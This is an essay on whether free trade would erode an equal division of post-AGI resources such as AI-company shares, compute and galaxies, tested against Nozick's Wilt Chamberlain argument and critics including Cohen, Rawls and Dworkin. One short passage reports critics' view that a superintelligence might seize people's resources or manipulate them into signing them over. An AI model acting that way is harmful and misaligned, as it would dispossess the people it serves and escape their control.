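# Would free exchange undo an equal division of resources after AGI?

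## What would be divided, and what holding a share would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the work that people do. Some economists, philosophers and forecasters have asked who should own the resources that such AI would make productive. One group of answers gives every person a claim, meaning a legal right to a share of some income, of the companies that run the AI, of computing power, or of the stars and galaxies that AI-built probes might one day reach. In the simplest version, all claims are equal. The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that equal holdings do not stay equal if people may do as they like with them, and that keeping them equal requires constant interference with people's choices. How well his argument applies after AGI depends largely on what the claims cover and what their holders may do with them.

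### Why ownership would matter more than work

Most households today live mainly on wages or on benefits that other people's wages help to pay for. A person with no savings can usually get by because somebody wants her labour. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) start from the possibility that AGI ends this. People who enter the transition with few savings could be unable to earn a living afterwards. Even if many well-paid jobs survive, Trammell and Ho expect that the capital share, the part of a society's income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers, may rise a great deal.

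If α is the capital share of income, someone who earns a fraction *w* of all wages and owns a fraction *k* of all capital receives (1 − α)*w* + α*k* of total income. A person with an average wage and no assets therefore receives 60 percent of the average income when α is 40 percent, but only 5 percent when α is 95 percent. She may still be better off than before, because if average income has grown twentyfold, 5 percent of it equals the whole of the old average. But she has fallen far behind anyone who owns an ordinary portfolio of shares, and she can't close the gap by working. As α approaches one, the distribution of income approaches the distribution of capital ownership.

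### Income, shares, computing power, space

Income is the easiest thing to divide. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that a group of AI forecasters published in July 2026, AI becomes able to do most white-collar jobs during the 2030s and voters respond with a "citizen's dividend". In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says the dividend starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million by 2035, because it rises with the production of computing power. A review of the scenario, *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), gives $45,000 for 2032, so the early figures are rough. Someone with such a claim receives money but owns no asset she could sell, unless the law lets her sign away future payments.

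Company shares carry a right to profits and often a vote. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more corporations develop AGI while governments encourage wide international shareholding and reduce the risk of shareholders being expropriated. Wide shareholding need not be equal, because investors buy according to their means. An equal division would require someone to hand out the shares.

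A claim on computing power might be a right to a set number of hours of processor time a year, which the holder could use to run her own AI systems or rent to a company. The shares could also be permits. In the AI 2040 scenario, governments cap robot production, and *Plan A, by AI-2040* gives a price of around $200,000 for a permit to build one robot. Where the law creates the scarcity, a state could give every citizen an equal number of permits and let manufacturers buy them.

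Resources in space could also be divided. According to *How to make the future better*, an essay from the research group Forethought, almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and how people allocate them could shape the future for a very long time. By one rough estimate, the reachable universe contains enough matter for 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way, or about two and a half for each person now alive. A share in a company can pay a dividend this year, but the nearest large galaxy is about two and a half million light-years away, so a probe would need at least that many years to reach it.

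### From cash payments to kill switches

Trammell and Ho sort the main proposals by how much control each would give people over the capital itself, rather than the income it produces. At one end they put philanthropy, in which the owners of the robots keep making yearly transfers to everyone else because they value one another's cooperation, which happens to depend on those transfers. They know of no one who proposes relying on this.

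Universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment from the government, comes next. Its recipients influence the capital only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate firms. A sovereign wealth fund goes a step further. The state owns assets and distributes the dividends, as Alaska's fund does, and it has a shareholder's powers over a company even if the company moves abroad. Under universal basic capital (UBC), each person owns assets in her own name, perhaps units of an index fund or equity in AI firms, and directly collects the dividends and casts any votes. Trammell and Ho also describe a deliberately extreme case, UBC with kill switches, in which each citizen owns particular machines or buildings and a device that can redirect, shut down or destroy them. Universal basic services, the free provision of everything from housing to food, concerns a separate choice, whether to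 give people cash or goods.

The case for moving towards the far end of this range rests on a worry that people will lose political power. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps in part because elites needed workers, and literate workers living in cities could organise strikes. Once robots do the work, a strike threatens no one, and a state that pays UBI might one day stop. The kill switch is meant to replace the strike. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already make large transfers to the old, the disabled and the destitute, whose labour has little market value. But this precedent is probably weaker than it looks, because today's pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and many of those workers are their children or expect to be pensioners themselves.

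Limits on transfer get only a brief mention. A government that pays UBI might restrict borrowing against future payments, as American law does with Social Security, to keep people from leaving themselves poor later in life. A government that hands out capital might restrict how much of it people can sell. Without such limits, the proposals become harder to tell apart. Someone who can sell her shares the day she gets them has in effect received cash, and someone who can borrow against a lifetime of UBI has in effect received a lump sum, which she can spend on shares. A sovereign wealth fund mostly avoids this problem because no citizen individually owns a share of it that she could sell. Nozick's objection therefore applies most strongly to UBC and to any similar scheme for space.

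### The AI 2040 plan for space

*AI 2040* contains such a scheme. The main text, *Plan A*, is by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four co-authors, and the AI Futures Project offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the plan, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives only in 2040. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance describe how space would be divided. Alexander says the team kept this material out of the main text because they feared that discussing which type of auction should determine who gets how many galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

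This outline draws on Alexander and on readers who argued over the epilogue after its release. In their account, people everywhere receive claims on space and may trade them for assets on Earth. Many of those who care little about distant galaxies sell, and people who were already rich before AGI buy, turning their existing fortunes into vast holdings in space. Critics object most that the epilogue treats this result as tolerable because even the poorest people in the scenario are rich by 2026 standards. The supplement does suggest some ways to slow this process, including a waiting period before anyone may sell and the release of resources in stages.

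It is less clear whether the shares are equal. One reader put each person's grant at a ten-billionth of the reachable universe in expectation, which would be an equal split among ten billion people. However, the epilogue also contains a plan to reserve a tenth of the resources for people who behaved altruistically, and if an auction decides how many galaxies someone gets, it favours those with more to bid. It is probably fair to say that the resources are widely spread, with a roughly equal core. From here on, this report considers a strictly equal division, which is a cleaner test of Nozick's objection because nobody can then blame later inequality on the starting shares.

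### What an owner may do with a claim

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights, and whoever designs a claim can include some of these rights and leave out others.

The right of *use* covers running one's own AI on one's own processors, settling one's region of space, or voting one's shares. It is rarely unlimited. The AI 2040 scenario, for example, forbids slavery and torture everywhere, whoever owns the star. The right to *income* covers dividends and rents. A *sale* permanently transfers the claim for a price, and a *gift* does so for nothing. With a *lease*, the owner gives up use for a period but keeps the title, though a thousand-year lease leaves her with little else. A *pledge* offers the claim as security for a loan. If the borrower cannot repay, the lender takes the claim, so a pledge may end in a transfer the borrower never wanted. *Bequest* settles who gets the claim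 when the holder dies. It would come up less often if medicine defeats ageing, which Alexander supposes will probably have happened by the end of the century. A holding could then stay with its first buyer for a very long time.

Existing law already separates the right to receive income from the right to transfer it. A retired American is entitled to Social Security income but cannot borrow against it, and an Alaskan gets a yearly dividend from the state's fund but has no unit of the fund to sell. Neither can turn the future payments into a lump sum. Below, a *tradable* claim is one that its holder may sell, give away, lease or pledge. An *inalienable* claim is one that she cannot transfer even if she wants to, though she can still use it and live on what it yields.

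### Claims, wealth and control

People who say that an equal division would not last may be thinking of the number of claims each person holds, each person's total wealth, or control over what happens to the resources. One of these can become unequal while another stays equal.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have $1 million in cash and one claim worth $1 million. Ana then sells her claim to Ben for $1 million. Ben now owns both claims and Ana owns none, so the claims are no longer divided equally, but each of them still has $2 million in total wealth.

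Wealth may diverge later. If the price of a claim triples, Ben has $6 million and Ana still has $2 million, or less if she has spent some of it. The change in price and any spending by Ana cause that gap, though the exchange at a fair price determined which of them would gain when the price rose. Wealth can also diverge when nobody trades, for instance if one region of space turns out to hold more usable matter than another of the same size.

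Control can be divided differently from wealth. If every claim carries a vote, Ben has both votes after the sale, although he is no richer than Ana. If the claims are non-voting shares, everyone can hold the same number forever while a few founders make the decisions. Spreading the votes evenly does not guarantee that ordinary holders have much say either. Trammell and Ho observe that a democratically run fund that votes its large block of shares aggressively might give citizens more influence over firms than they would have as millions of separate shareholders. They also raise the possibility that in a world of self-replicating autonomous drones, the wealthiest could easily turn their resources into undue political or economic power. Counting claims would be a poor way to measure that danger.

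### Whether anyone would honour the claims

A claim is worth something only if someone enforces it. States do this on Earth, but it is much harder across space, where an aggressor could seize a galaxy and the neighbours might not hear about it for millions of years. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) takes up a suggestion from the AI 2040 supplement that every probe sent to settle another star system should carry a superintelligent AI, which would stop the colony from sending out probes to seize what belongs to others. The name alludes to Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends against attack. The AI could also enforce bargains between distant parties, which buyers and sellers of far-off resources might well need. The paper itself leans against the proposal unless there are strong guarantees that the AI would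 enforce only a narrow code.

Some critics doubt that people would keep their shares at all. They argue that property rights are entries in government databases that last only while someone with enough force upholds them, and that a superintelligence stronger than any government would have little reason to respect them. It could take the resources or find a legal way to get people to sign them over. Even a benevolent superintelligence might see no point in preserving the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it arrived. If these critics are right, there will be nothing to trade, and Nozick's question will not arise. From here on, we assume that people and AI systems respect the claims and that some authority enforces them.

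## Nozick's argument that free transfers upset equal holdings

Nozick held that free transfers would upset equal holdings and that nobody would have grounds to call the result unjust. In *Distributive Justice*, the seventh chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) directed the argument at every theory that judges a society by how its wealth is spread. Before making the argument, he sketched a rival theory of his own.

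### The entitlement theory

Nozick's entitlement theory has three principles. The principle of acquisition covers how someone comes to own an unowned thing. The principle of transfer covers how ownership passes from one person to another by sale or gift, and it excludes theft and fraud. The principle of rectification covers what people owe one another when someone has broken either of the first two. In a world without past wrongs, a person is entitled to a holding only if she justly acquired it when it was unowned, or received it by a just transfer from someone entitled to it. A distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they hold.

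Nozick does not fill in the details of any of these principles. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia: The Aftershock*, an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, the philosopher Eric Mack says he thinks Nozick was wise to leave them out, because what counts as taking ownership of a field or a seam of ore probably depends on local convention. Mack also thinks the general idea matches how people ordinarily reason. If we wonder whether a neighbour has a right to the car in her driveway, we ask how she got it, not whether everyone else has an equally nice one.

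Nozick compares just transfers to valid steps in logic. Valid steps from true premises lead only to true conclusions, and in the same way "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just". But he points out that, while a conclusion is true if someone *could* have validly deduced it from true premises, a holding is just only if the just steps really took place. A thief isn't entitled to the money he stole, even though his victims could have given it to him.

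Most other theories of justice require holdings to fit what Nozick calls a pattern. Some make holdings vary with merit, need, effort or some combination of these, while others, such as a rule of equal shares, depend only on the amounts people hold. The term also covers an egalitarian view that evens things out over time by giving more now to someone who had less before, since it still depends only on how much people have had and not on how they came to have it.

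### Wilt Chamberlain's quarters

Nozick asks readers to imagine that their favourite distribution is in place, and calls it D1. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star, then signs a one-year contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of every ticket to a home game. Spectators drop the 25 cents into a separate box with his name on it. A million people come during the season, and Chamberlain ends it with $250,000, more than anyone else has. Nozick calls the new distribution D2.

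Nozick argues that nothing in the move from D1 to D2 could have made D2 unjust. The spectators were entitled to their money under D1, and they chose to spend the quarter on watching Chamberlain when they could have spent it on candy bars. The people who stayed at home still have the same shares as before. Nozick can't see how a transfer between two people could give a third person a claim on money she had no claim on before the transfer. She may envy Chamberlain, but Nozick finds it incomprehensible that envy could be the basis for a claim of justice.

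He then moves the story to a socialist society that meets everyone's needs. Chamberlain does his assigned work and plays basketball afterwards for extra money. Someone else melts down a few possessions, builds a machine from the metal, and offers a weekly philosophy lecture to anyone who turns the handle or supplies raw materials. The result is a small private factory, which the society could prevent only by forbidding "capitalist acts between consenting adults". People would do such things even with their needs met, because they want more than they need. Nozick, for example, would have liked the resources of Widener Library, Harvard's main library, in his back yard.

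### A prediction and a judgement

The chapter contains two arguments, which are easy to run together. One reaches a judgement about D2:

1. Everyone is entitled to what she holds under D1.
2. Anyone who is entitled to a thing may transfer it to whoever will accept it.
3. The spectators hand over their quarters voluntarily, without force or fraud.
4. People outside the exchange keep their own shares, and they had no claim on what changed hands.
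5. Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just.

It follows that D2 is just. The other argument makes a prediction:

6. People who are free to transfer what they hold will do so, because they want different things.
7. Their transfers will almost never happen to preserve the original pattern.
8. Only by stopping transfers, or by repeatedly taking back what people have received, can anyone keep the pattern in place.

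It follows that no pattern lasts without continual interference in people's lives.

Nozick considers the reply that people might voluntarily avoid upsetting the pattern. They would all have to want to keep the pattern more than anything else, know which of their own actions would disturb it, and coordinate with strangers far away. AI might make the last two conditions easier to meet, since a system that tracked every holding could warn people before a disruptive trade and suggest another to offset it, but it would not make people want to comply. Nozick also mentions in a footnote that some unplanned process might return a disturbed distribution to its pattern, though he says only that someone should look into the possibility.

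The prediction can be true even when the judgement is false. Nozick gives something close to an example. A buyer makes secret bids to all the owners of a vital substance, and each sells because she believes she can easily buy more from the others. The buyer ends up with the whole supply, so sales that nobody forced have undone the old distribution. Nozick would not let him charge whatever he liked for it. Following John Locke, who held that anyone who takes something from nature must leave enough and as good for others, Nozick attaches a proviso to all property. Nobody may take or buy up so much of a thing that others become worse off than if it had stayed free for everyone to use.

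The judgement can also be true when the prediction is false. Imagine ten people who each own a tenth of an island and are too attached to their land to sell it. Their equal division lasts for centuries without any interference. It may still be true that if one had sold to another, the resulting inequality would have been just.

An objection to equality needs both the prediction and the judgement. Someone who accepts only the prediction can reply that equality is worth the continual interference needed to maintain it, and that governments already interfere continually to stop burglary. The judgement gives a reason to think that interfering to maintain equality is wrong, because it takes from people what they justly own.

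The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reads Nozick as accusing pattern theorists of inconsistency, since they give people shares in the name of justice and then treat the ordinary use of those shares as a source of injustice. It rejects the common reading that he argues simply that equality conflicts with liberty and that liberty matters more, though it partly blames his remark about continuous interference for that reading. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* agrees, and notes that a defender of patterns could answer the simpler charge with "so much the worse for individual freedom". The charge of inconsistency is harder to dismiss, but it depends heavily on premise 2. Someone who meant from the start to give people limited rights does not contradict herself by enforcing the limits. G. A. Cohen, Thomas Nagel, John Rawls and Ronald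 Dworkin have all disputed the move from D1 to D2, on different grounds.

### The premises for post-AGI claims

For post-AGI resources, D1 could be a world in which ten billion people each hold one equal claim. Nozick would probably have denied that they were all entitled to claims on AI companies. He thinks that whoever makes something is entitled to it if they paid for the materials and help, and he complains that people who ask how to distribute goods from scratch "treat objects as if they appeared from nowhere". But he allows that a complete theory of justice might have to cover things that really did appear from nowhere, and that the usual principles of distribution might be useful for those things.

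Uninhabited galaxies come close to that case. Nozick doubts that working on a thing is enough to settle who owns it, and asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. Leaving such puzzles open mattered little in 1974. He cites an estimate by the economist David Friedman that land rents and the price of raw materials in the ground made up at most 5 percent of American national income. If most wealth eventually comes from matter and energy that nobody has yet used, the rules for first ownership will decide most of what anyone has. Nozick's theory therefore seems to leave more room for an equal division of space than for an equal division of existing companies. In the Chamberlain argument, however, he grants his opponents whatever starting distribution they like, so an egalitarian can't avoid the conclusion by insisting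 that the equal claims were just.

She can point out that the claims are only part of what people own. In the AI 2040 scenario, many buyers pay with fortunes they made before AGI. D1 then consists of equal claims plus very unequal amounts of cash. By Nozick's reasoning, the later distribution counts as just only if the buyers were also entitled to the cash. If some of it came from fraud or conquest, his principle of rectification would apply first.

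The right to transfer a claim depends on how legislators write it. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* (2026), a reply to the scenario, treats tradability as a design choice and argues for making claims inalienable. Nozick asks what the shares in D1 were for, if not to do something with. The holder of an inalienable claim can still use it and draw an income from it, but she can't give it to a friend who needs it more. Nozick makes this objection to patterns in general, which he thinks let people spend resources on themselves but not on others.

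A transfer is voluntary only if no one forces or defrauds the seller. The spectators in Nozick's Wilt Chamberlain example know what they are getting for a quarter, but someone who sells a region of space may know little about its value, and the buyer may have a better AI adviser. Ignorance alone doesn't make a sale fraudulent on Nozick's theory, so many one-sided bargains would still count as just.

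The claim about third parties is also harder to defend than it was for basketball. Suppose a thousand people own a company with one vote each, and one of them buys 500 votes from the others. Carla, who sold nothing, still has her vote, but it can no longer decide anything. Nozick concedes in a footnote that a transfer may change what a third party can do, but he replies that this problem does not arise for goods that people value purely for their own sake. That roughly describes a concert, but not a voting share or a claim on robots or energy that could make its owner powerful.

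Nozick's proviso would restrain a buyer in extreme cases. If one person bought the claims to everything people need to live, he could not charge what he liked or turn the others away. But the proviso requires only that people be no worse off than if nobody had ever owned the resources, which is a very low standard. A buyer could own nearly every galaxy without violating the proviso if everyone who had sold to him still lived comfortably.

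### What would take the place of Chamberlain's talent

In both of Nozick's stories, wealth moves because someone works: Chamberlain plays basketball, and the owner of the machine gives lectures. After AGI there may be little demand for human work, and Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten includes entrepreneurs' work in the labour that AI would make cheap. In that case, free exchange would upset an equal division only if wealth moved for some other reason.

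Some human work may keep its value because a human does it. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Imas expects workers to move into a "relational sector", where the person who provides a good or service is part of what the customer pays for. Imas's reason, given on the Dwarkesh Podcast, is that humans are naturally scarce. Most jobs of this kind would not upset an equal division by much, since a tutor or nurse who sees one client at a time can collect from only a few dozen people a year. A performer has no such limit. If 100 million fans each pay a singer a ten-thousandth of a year's income, she receives 10,000 times the average income. It is uncertain how many humans would keep such audiences once robots could be wittier and more charming than any of them, but a few would be enough to make wealth unequal. The singer's fans would still hold all their claims, because they paid her out of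 income, so claims would become unequal only if she used the money to buy some.

Scarce places could also upset equal holdings. An AI-run economy could print everyone a copy of every book in Widener Library, but it could not give everyone a house next to the original building. The owner of such a site can collect rent without having any talent. Equal claims to space might also differ in value by luck, if one region lies on a route that everyone else wants to use.

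Gifts can upset equal holdings without talent or scarcity. Nozick calls families "disturbing" to patterned theories because parents constantly transfer things to their children. If two parents with one claim each leave both claims to an only child, while the couple next door divides theirs among four, the only child has two claims and each of the neighbours' children has half of one. That is a four-to-one ratio after one generation, without any sales. A church or political movement whose members donated their claims could build up a much larger holding. AGI gives people no reason to stop making such gifts, and they may have more to give.

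Selling the claims themselves would upset equal holdings most directly. A basketball fan who pays a quarter gives up a tiny part of her share and can afford to do it again the next week, while someone who sells her claim gives up the whole source of her future income in one transaction. A fair price would leave her just as wealthy that day, as Ana was when she sold to Ben, but the claims would immediately be unequal. This could happen without anyone like Chamberlain, as long as some people wanted money now and others wanted claims.

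An equal distribution of wealth could also break down without any transfer, a possibility Nozick's argument leaves out. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argues that once AI makes capital a true substitute for labour, almost everything will eventually belong to those who start out richest and save and invest the most, unless governments tax capital heavily. Even if everyone started with the same wealth, some people would save more than others, and a ban on selling claims would not stop them from reinvesting their income while others spent theirs.

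### Which patterns would break

Strict equality is the easiest pattern to upset, because one fan dropping a quarter in Chamberlain's box is enough. Nozick says that voluntary actions can overturn any pattern "with any egalitarian component", which leaves open how quickly or how often this would happen. A rule that nobody may own more than a hundred times the average would allow almost every purchase and gift, and officials would need to intervene only against a few very large holders.

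Free transfers also upset equality over a lifetime less easily than equality at every moment. Weltman, in *Robert Nozick's "Wilt Chamberlain" Argument for Libertarianism*, describes a government that taxes Chamberlain a little more each year and spends the money on the least wealthy, so that the difference shrinks gradually and nobody has to seize the box after the game. If people stop dying of old age after AGI, there would be no lifetime total to equalise, and the government would have to choose a period, perhaps fifty years, to equalise over instead.

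A guaranteed minimum barely conflicts with free exchange. Chamberlain's season leaves each spectator 25 cents poorer, which will not push anyone into poverty. A person could fall below the minimum by selling her claim and spending the proceeds, but a state fund that paid everyone a dividend would protect her without undoing the sale. If taxes paid for the minimum, Nozick would still object. He regards a tax on earnings from labour as "on a par with forced labor", because it takes the product of hours someone has worked. That comparison would be much weaker in an economy where AI does the work and most income comes from capital. Nozick wanted to extend the comparison to interest and profits but left that to "a fuller discussion".

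Free exchange can't upset a rule that covers only starting points. If the rule is that everyone alive on a certain day receives one claim, later sales don't change the fact that everyone received one. This fits Nozick's conjecture that any pattern is either unstable or one that his own entitlement system would satisfy anyway. The rule becomes more demanding if it also covers people born later. To give each newcomer an equal claim, a government would have to keep reserving resources or taking them from existing holders for as long as people had children.

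## Whether a fair start and free transfers make the result fair

In Nozick's basketball story, the fans willingly give up quarters they own, Wilt Chamberlain ends the season rich, and nobody does anything wrong. Most philosophers who reject Nozick's conclusion accept all of this. They disagree with him about what exactly the fans owned, whether the people who stayed home lost anything, and what happens when many such deals accumulate.

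### What the fans owned

Nozick lets his opponents choose the starting distribution, but he assumes that people have an unlimited right to sell or give away whatever they hold under it. Someone who believes in equal shares may not have meant to grant such rights. Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, credits this objection to Thomas Nagel, who reviewed Nozick's book in 1975, and to several later critics. Vallentyne's example is a piece of land with a public right of way across it. If the owner sells the land, the sale is valid, but the buyer can't close the path because the owner had no right to close it.

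Vallentyne then imagines a society in which each person owns all her property only on the condition that its market value is no more than 150 percent of the average. Anything above that belongs to the king. A million fans can still each give Chamberlain 25 cents, but they can give him only a conditional right to each quarter. Once he passes the limit, justice requires him to hand the surplus to the king, even though every transfer was just.

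A legislature could write a similar condition into post-AGI claims. Suppose ten billion people each start with one claim of equal value, and nobody may keep more than one and a half. Since no one would pay for a surplus she couldn't keep, at least two-thirds of them would still hold something, however freely they traded. If a surplus did arise, a king who collected it might become the largest holder of all, so a common fund that pays everyone looks like a better choice.

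The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats the philosopher Hillel Steiner's quip that patterned theories "create rights to interfere with the rights that they have created". This fits a government that gives people full ownership and then takes the proceeds when it dislikes the result, but not Vallentyne's society, because Chamberlain never had a right to the surplus there.

A libertarian can reply that legislators have no right to leave out the right of disposal. In a foreword to a later edition of Nozick's book, Nagel wrote that liberals do not count "an unlimited natural right to acquire and dispose of private property" among the basic rights. Mark Friedman answers him in Natural Rights Libertarian's *ASU Turns Forty, and Thomas Nagel Recants…Sort Of*. Nagel thinks that people have a protected sphere of mental autonomy, and that the state therefore may not censor even hateful speech.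 Friedman argues that whatever entitles adults to say stupid and offensive things should also entitle them to decide what to do with their money.

Friedman's question has some force for wages or for a house that someone built, but much less for a galaxy. Nobody made the galaxy or has ever been there, and its owner has title to it only because a law or treaty gave it to her. A law that gives her a share she can't sell takes away nothing she had before. Speech also differs from ownership because a person can speak without excluding anyone from anything, while a title to a galaxy excludes everyone else from it.

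Libertarians sometimes say that people who dislike an egalitarian society should be free to leave it. The Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation, concedes that this does not answer Nagel. He denies that people have property rights independently of society, so he would not agree that those who leave may take "their" property with them. The same dispute would arise if a large holder of claims left for another star and declared herself outside Earth's jurisdiction.

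Nozick's own theory also limits ownership in a way that his basketball example leaves out. He considers a man who owns one of several water holes in a desert when all the others dry up, through no fault of his. Nozick says the man may no longer charge what he likes for water. Vallentyne takes this to mean that the Lockean proviso, the rule against leaving others worse off, limits ownership for as long as it lasts, not only when someone first acquires the property. On this reading, nobody fully owns anything except herself, so Nozick and his critics agree that property comes with conditions but disagree about how strict they are.

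How strict Nozick's proviso is depends on what "worse off" is compared with. Crooked Timber's *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) objects that Nozick seems to compare a free market with a state of nature in which nobody owns anything, when he should compare it with the status quo. The proviso would be far stricter if the status quo were an equal division of claims. A buyer would have to leave everyone who hadn't sold to him at least as well off as they were when each person held one of ten billion claims. A libertarian could answer that the status quo deserves no special protection, since protecting it in a slave society would protect the slaveholders. But that answer is weaker here, because Nozick has already granted, for the sake of argument, that the equal division was just.

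The critics have shown that Nozick's conclusion depends on full ownership, which he did not argue for, and that conditional ownership is at least coherent. But anyone who thinks a legislature should limit what people may do with their claims still has to give a reason for the limits.

### People who sold nothing

Nozick says that the people who stayed at home still have their shares. In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, first published in 1977, G. A. Cohen replies that what someone can do with her share depends partly on what other people have. Suppose Dora has saved $100,000 for the last house by the lake, and nobody else in the village has as much. Chamberlain arrives with his $250,000 and outbids her. She still has her $100,000, but she can no longer buy the house.

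Nozick has an answer to cases like Dora's. He imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry, and who all rank the other sex in the same order. The two ranked highest marry each other, then the next two, and so on, until the last woman and the last man must choose between each other and staying single. Each would have preferred someone else. But the other 50 people had the right to marry as they did, so Nozick concludes that the last two still choose voluntarily and that nobody has wronged them.

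This seems right about the house. Losing an auction is not an injustice, and a society that protected people from every such loss would have to forbid almost everything. But Cohen worries more about power than about prices. Philosophy, et cetera (2005), a philosophy blog, quotes his argument that society may limit holdings to prevent anyone from gaining "an unacceptable amount of power over others". The last couple in Nozick's story have few options, but they don't have to take orders from the couple at the top. People may have to take orders from a man who owns all the houses in their town and funds the police.

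A libertarian might say that the law should punish threats and bribery and leave the fortune alone. That is probably enough when the fortune is modest and the courts are independent of its owner, but not when the owner can afford to choose the judges. By the time anyone finds out, it may be too late to take the fortune away. A society that cares about this kind of power therefore has a reason to limit holdings before anyone abuses them.

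Cohen also doubts that all the fans would pay. Nozick assumes that anyone willing to pay 25 cents to see Chamberlain play would also be willing to pay it to Chamberlain himself. But people who have chosen to live in an equal society might value its equality, foresee that his fortune could divide them into classes, and decide that seeing him play isn't worth that risk.

Some of them surely would, but this is hard to rely on when each person's decision makes almost no difference. Suppose Carla's company has a thousand owners with one vote each, and the buyer offers the others $10 more than each share is worth. Once in control, he will raise the price of something they all buy, which will cost each of them $50 whether she sold or not. An owner who sells gains $10 and changes nothing, unless hers is the vote that gives him control. If enough owners reason this way, their voluntary sales lead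 to a result almost nobody wanted, with every seller $40 worse off and every other owner $50 worse off.

Libertarians can reply that the owners could have protected themselves by signing an agreement not to sell, binding only if nearly everyone signed. AI agents might make such an agreement very easy to negotiate. This is a good answer for a thousand owners, but among ten billion, some would refuse to sign unless the others paid them, and people not yet born can't sign anything.

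### Fair deals with an unfair sum

In "The Basic Structure as Subject", John Rawls starts from an idea he finds attractive, that a society should develop through fair agreements from a just beginning. He accepts that each agreement may be fair on its own. But over a long period, he argues, their combined effects are likely to concentrate property in a few hands, and this can destroy the conditions that made the agreements fair. His objection applies even if nobody abuses a fortune or sells against their own interests.

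On an imaginary island, fifty families each own a farm, and a tenant who dislikes one landlord's terms can go to another. After a century of honest sales and bequests, one family owns forty-five of the farms. Contract law has not changed, and tenants still sign their leases without force or fraud, but most of them now have almost nobody else to bargain with. Rawls's point against Nozick's rule about just steps is that whether a step is just depends partly on the circumstances in which people take it, and earlier steps can change those circumstances without anyone noticing.

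Rawls proposes a division of labour to prevent this. Individuals follow the ordinary rules of contract and may otherwise do as they please with what they own, while separate laws on inheritance, taxation and education maintain what Rawls calls background justice. This includes a fair opportunity for everyone to succeed, and political rights that are worth roughly as much to the poor as to the rich. Individuals are not responsible for maintaining it through their own transactions, because nobody selling a farm can work out what her sale will do to the island in a hundred years, and it would be absurd to require her to try.

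He later compared such laws to the draft in professional basketball, where the lowest-finishing teams choose new players first. The draft keeps the teams evenly matched enough for the games to be worth watching. It constantly disturbs the distribution of talent that the teams would otherwise reach, but it is a league rule that every team knows about before the season starts.

Rawls answers the complaint about continual interference in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his most direct reply to Nozick is that "taxes and restrictions are all in principle foreseeable", because people acquire their holdings knowing that the law will require certain transfers. If Chamberlain signs his contract under a law that taxes such income at 70 percent, he was never entitled to more than $75,000 of the $250,000, so collecting the rest does not seize his property.

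The encyclopedia also gives a libertarian reply. Preferences, opportunities and knowledge change unpredictably, so a government that wants to keep the worst-off as rich as possible will have to keep changing its rules unpredictably too, and each new rule will upset somebody's plans. Rawls himself says that the basic structure always needs adjusting. This objection would be stronger after AGI, because the economy might change more in a year than it used to in a generation.

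This is a good argument against trying to maximise anything through the tax code, but a much weaker one against a simple formula. For example, a law might take 2 percent a year of any holdings above a hundred times the average. People couldn't predict what they would owe in thirty years, but they would know the rule, much as someone with a variable-rate mortgage knows how the bank will set her payments. The formula might work badly, and later legislators might want to change it, but it would not need constant revision just because people traded.

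Rawls's theory applies less clearly to claims on resources after AGI than to wages. He wanted to know how people who cooperate should share what they produce. He did not mean his theory to settle how to divide a given stock of goods among people who had no part in making them. Uninhabited galaxies are such a stock. If AI systems also do all the work on Earth, it is unclear in what sense citizens are cooperating to produce anything. This probably weakens the case for Rawls's principle that economic inequalities must benefit the worst-off. It does little to weaken his argument about political rights, since people would still live under common laws and need a say in them.

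### An equal auction, followed by luck

In 1981, Ronald Dworkin published a theory of equality that allows a lot of trade. Heath (2004) explains in *Dworkin's auction* that the theory centres on a thought experiment in which shipwreck survivors want to divide the resources of an uninhabited island equally. Each survivor gets the same number of clamshells to bid with. An auctioneer prices every item and adjusts the prices until each item has exactly one buyer. The division passes Dworkin's "envy test" if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle of goods to her own.

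The result passes the envy test because everyone has *B* clamshells, so every bundle anyone buys costs at most *B*. Ana could therefore have bought Ben's bundle at the final prices, and would have done so if she had preferred it. Heath denies any conceptual connection between the auction and the envy test, and he is right to the extent that the proof relies on equal budgets. If Ben had started with twice as many clamshells, the same auction could have left Ana wishing for his bundle.

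An equal division of identical claims would pass the envy test without an auction, since everyone would have the same thing. But it would suit some people badly. Someone who wants to live near her grandchildren has little use for a share of a distant galaxy, and someone who dreams of settling one may not care where he lives in the meantime. If they trade, both get bundles they prefer, and the trade need not give either a reason to envy the other. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2022), a set of course notes on Dworkin and other theorists, makes the same point with a tiny Manhattan apartment that could be equal in value to a large Wyoming ranch. So on Dworkin's view, the division of resources can still be equal even if some people end up with all the galaxies and others with none.

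However, Dworkin's theory requires the buyers to have paid with equal resources. The pre-AGI fortunes in the AI 2040 scenario are like private chests of clamshells that some of the survivors brought ashore. Everyone's equal claims make the bidding less unequal, but some inequality remains, so Dworkin's theory doesn't support the outcome.

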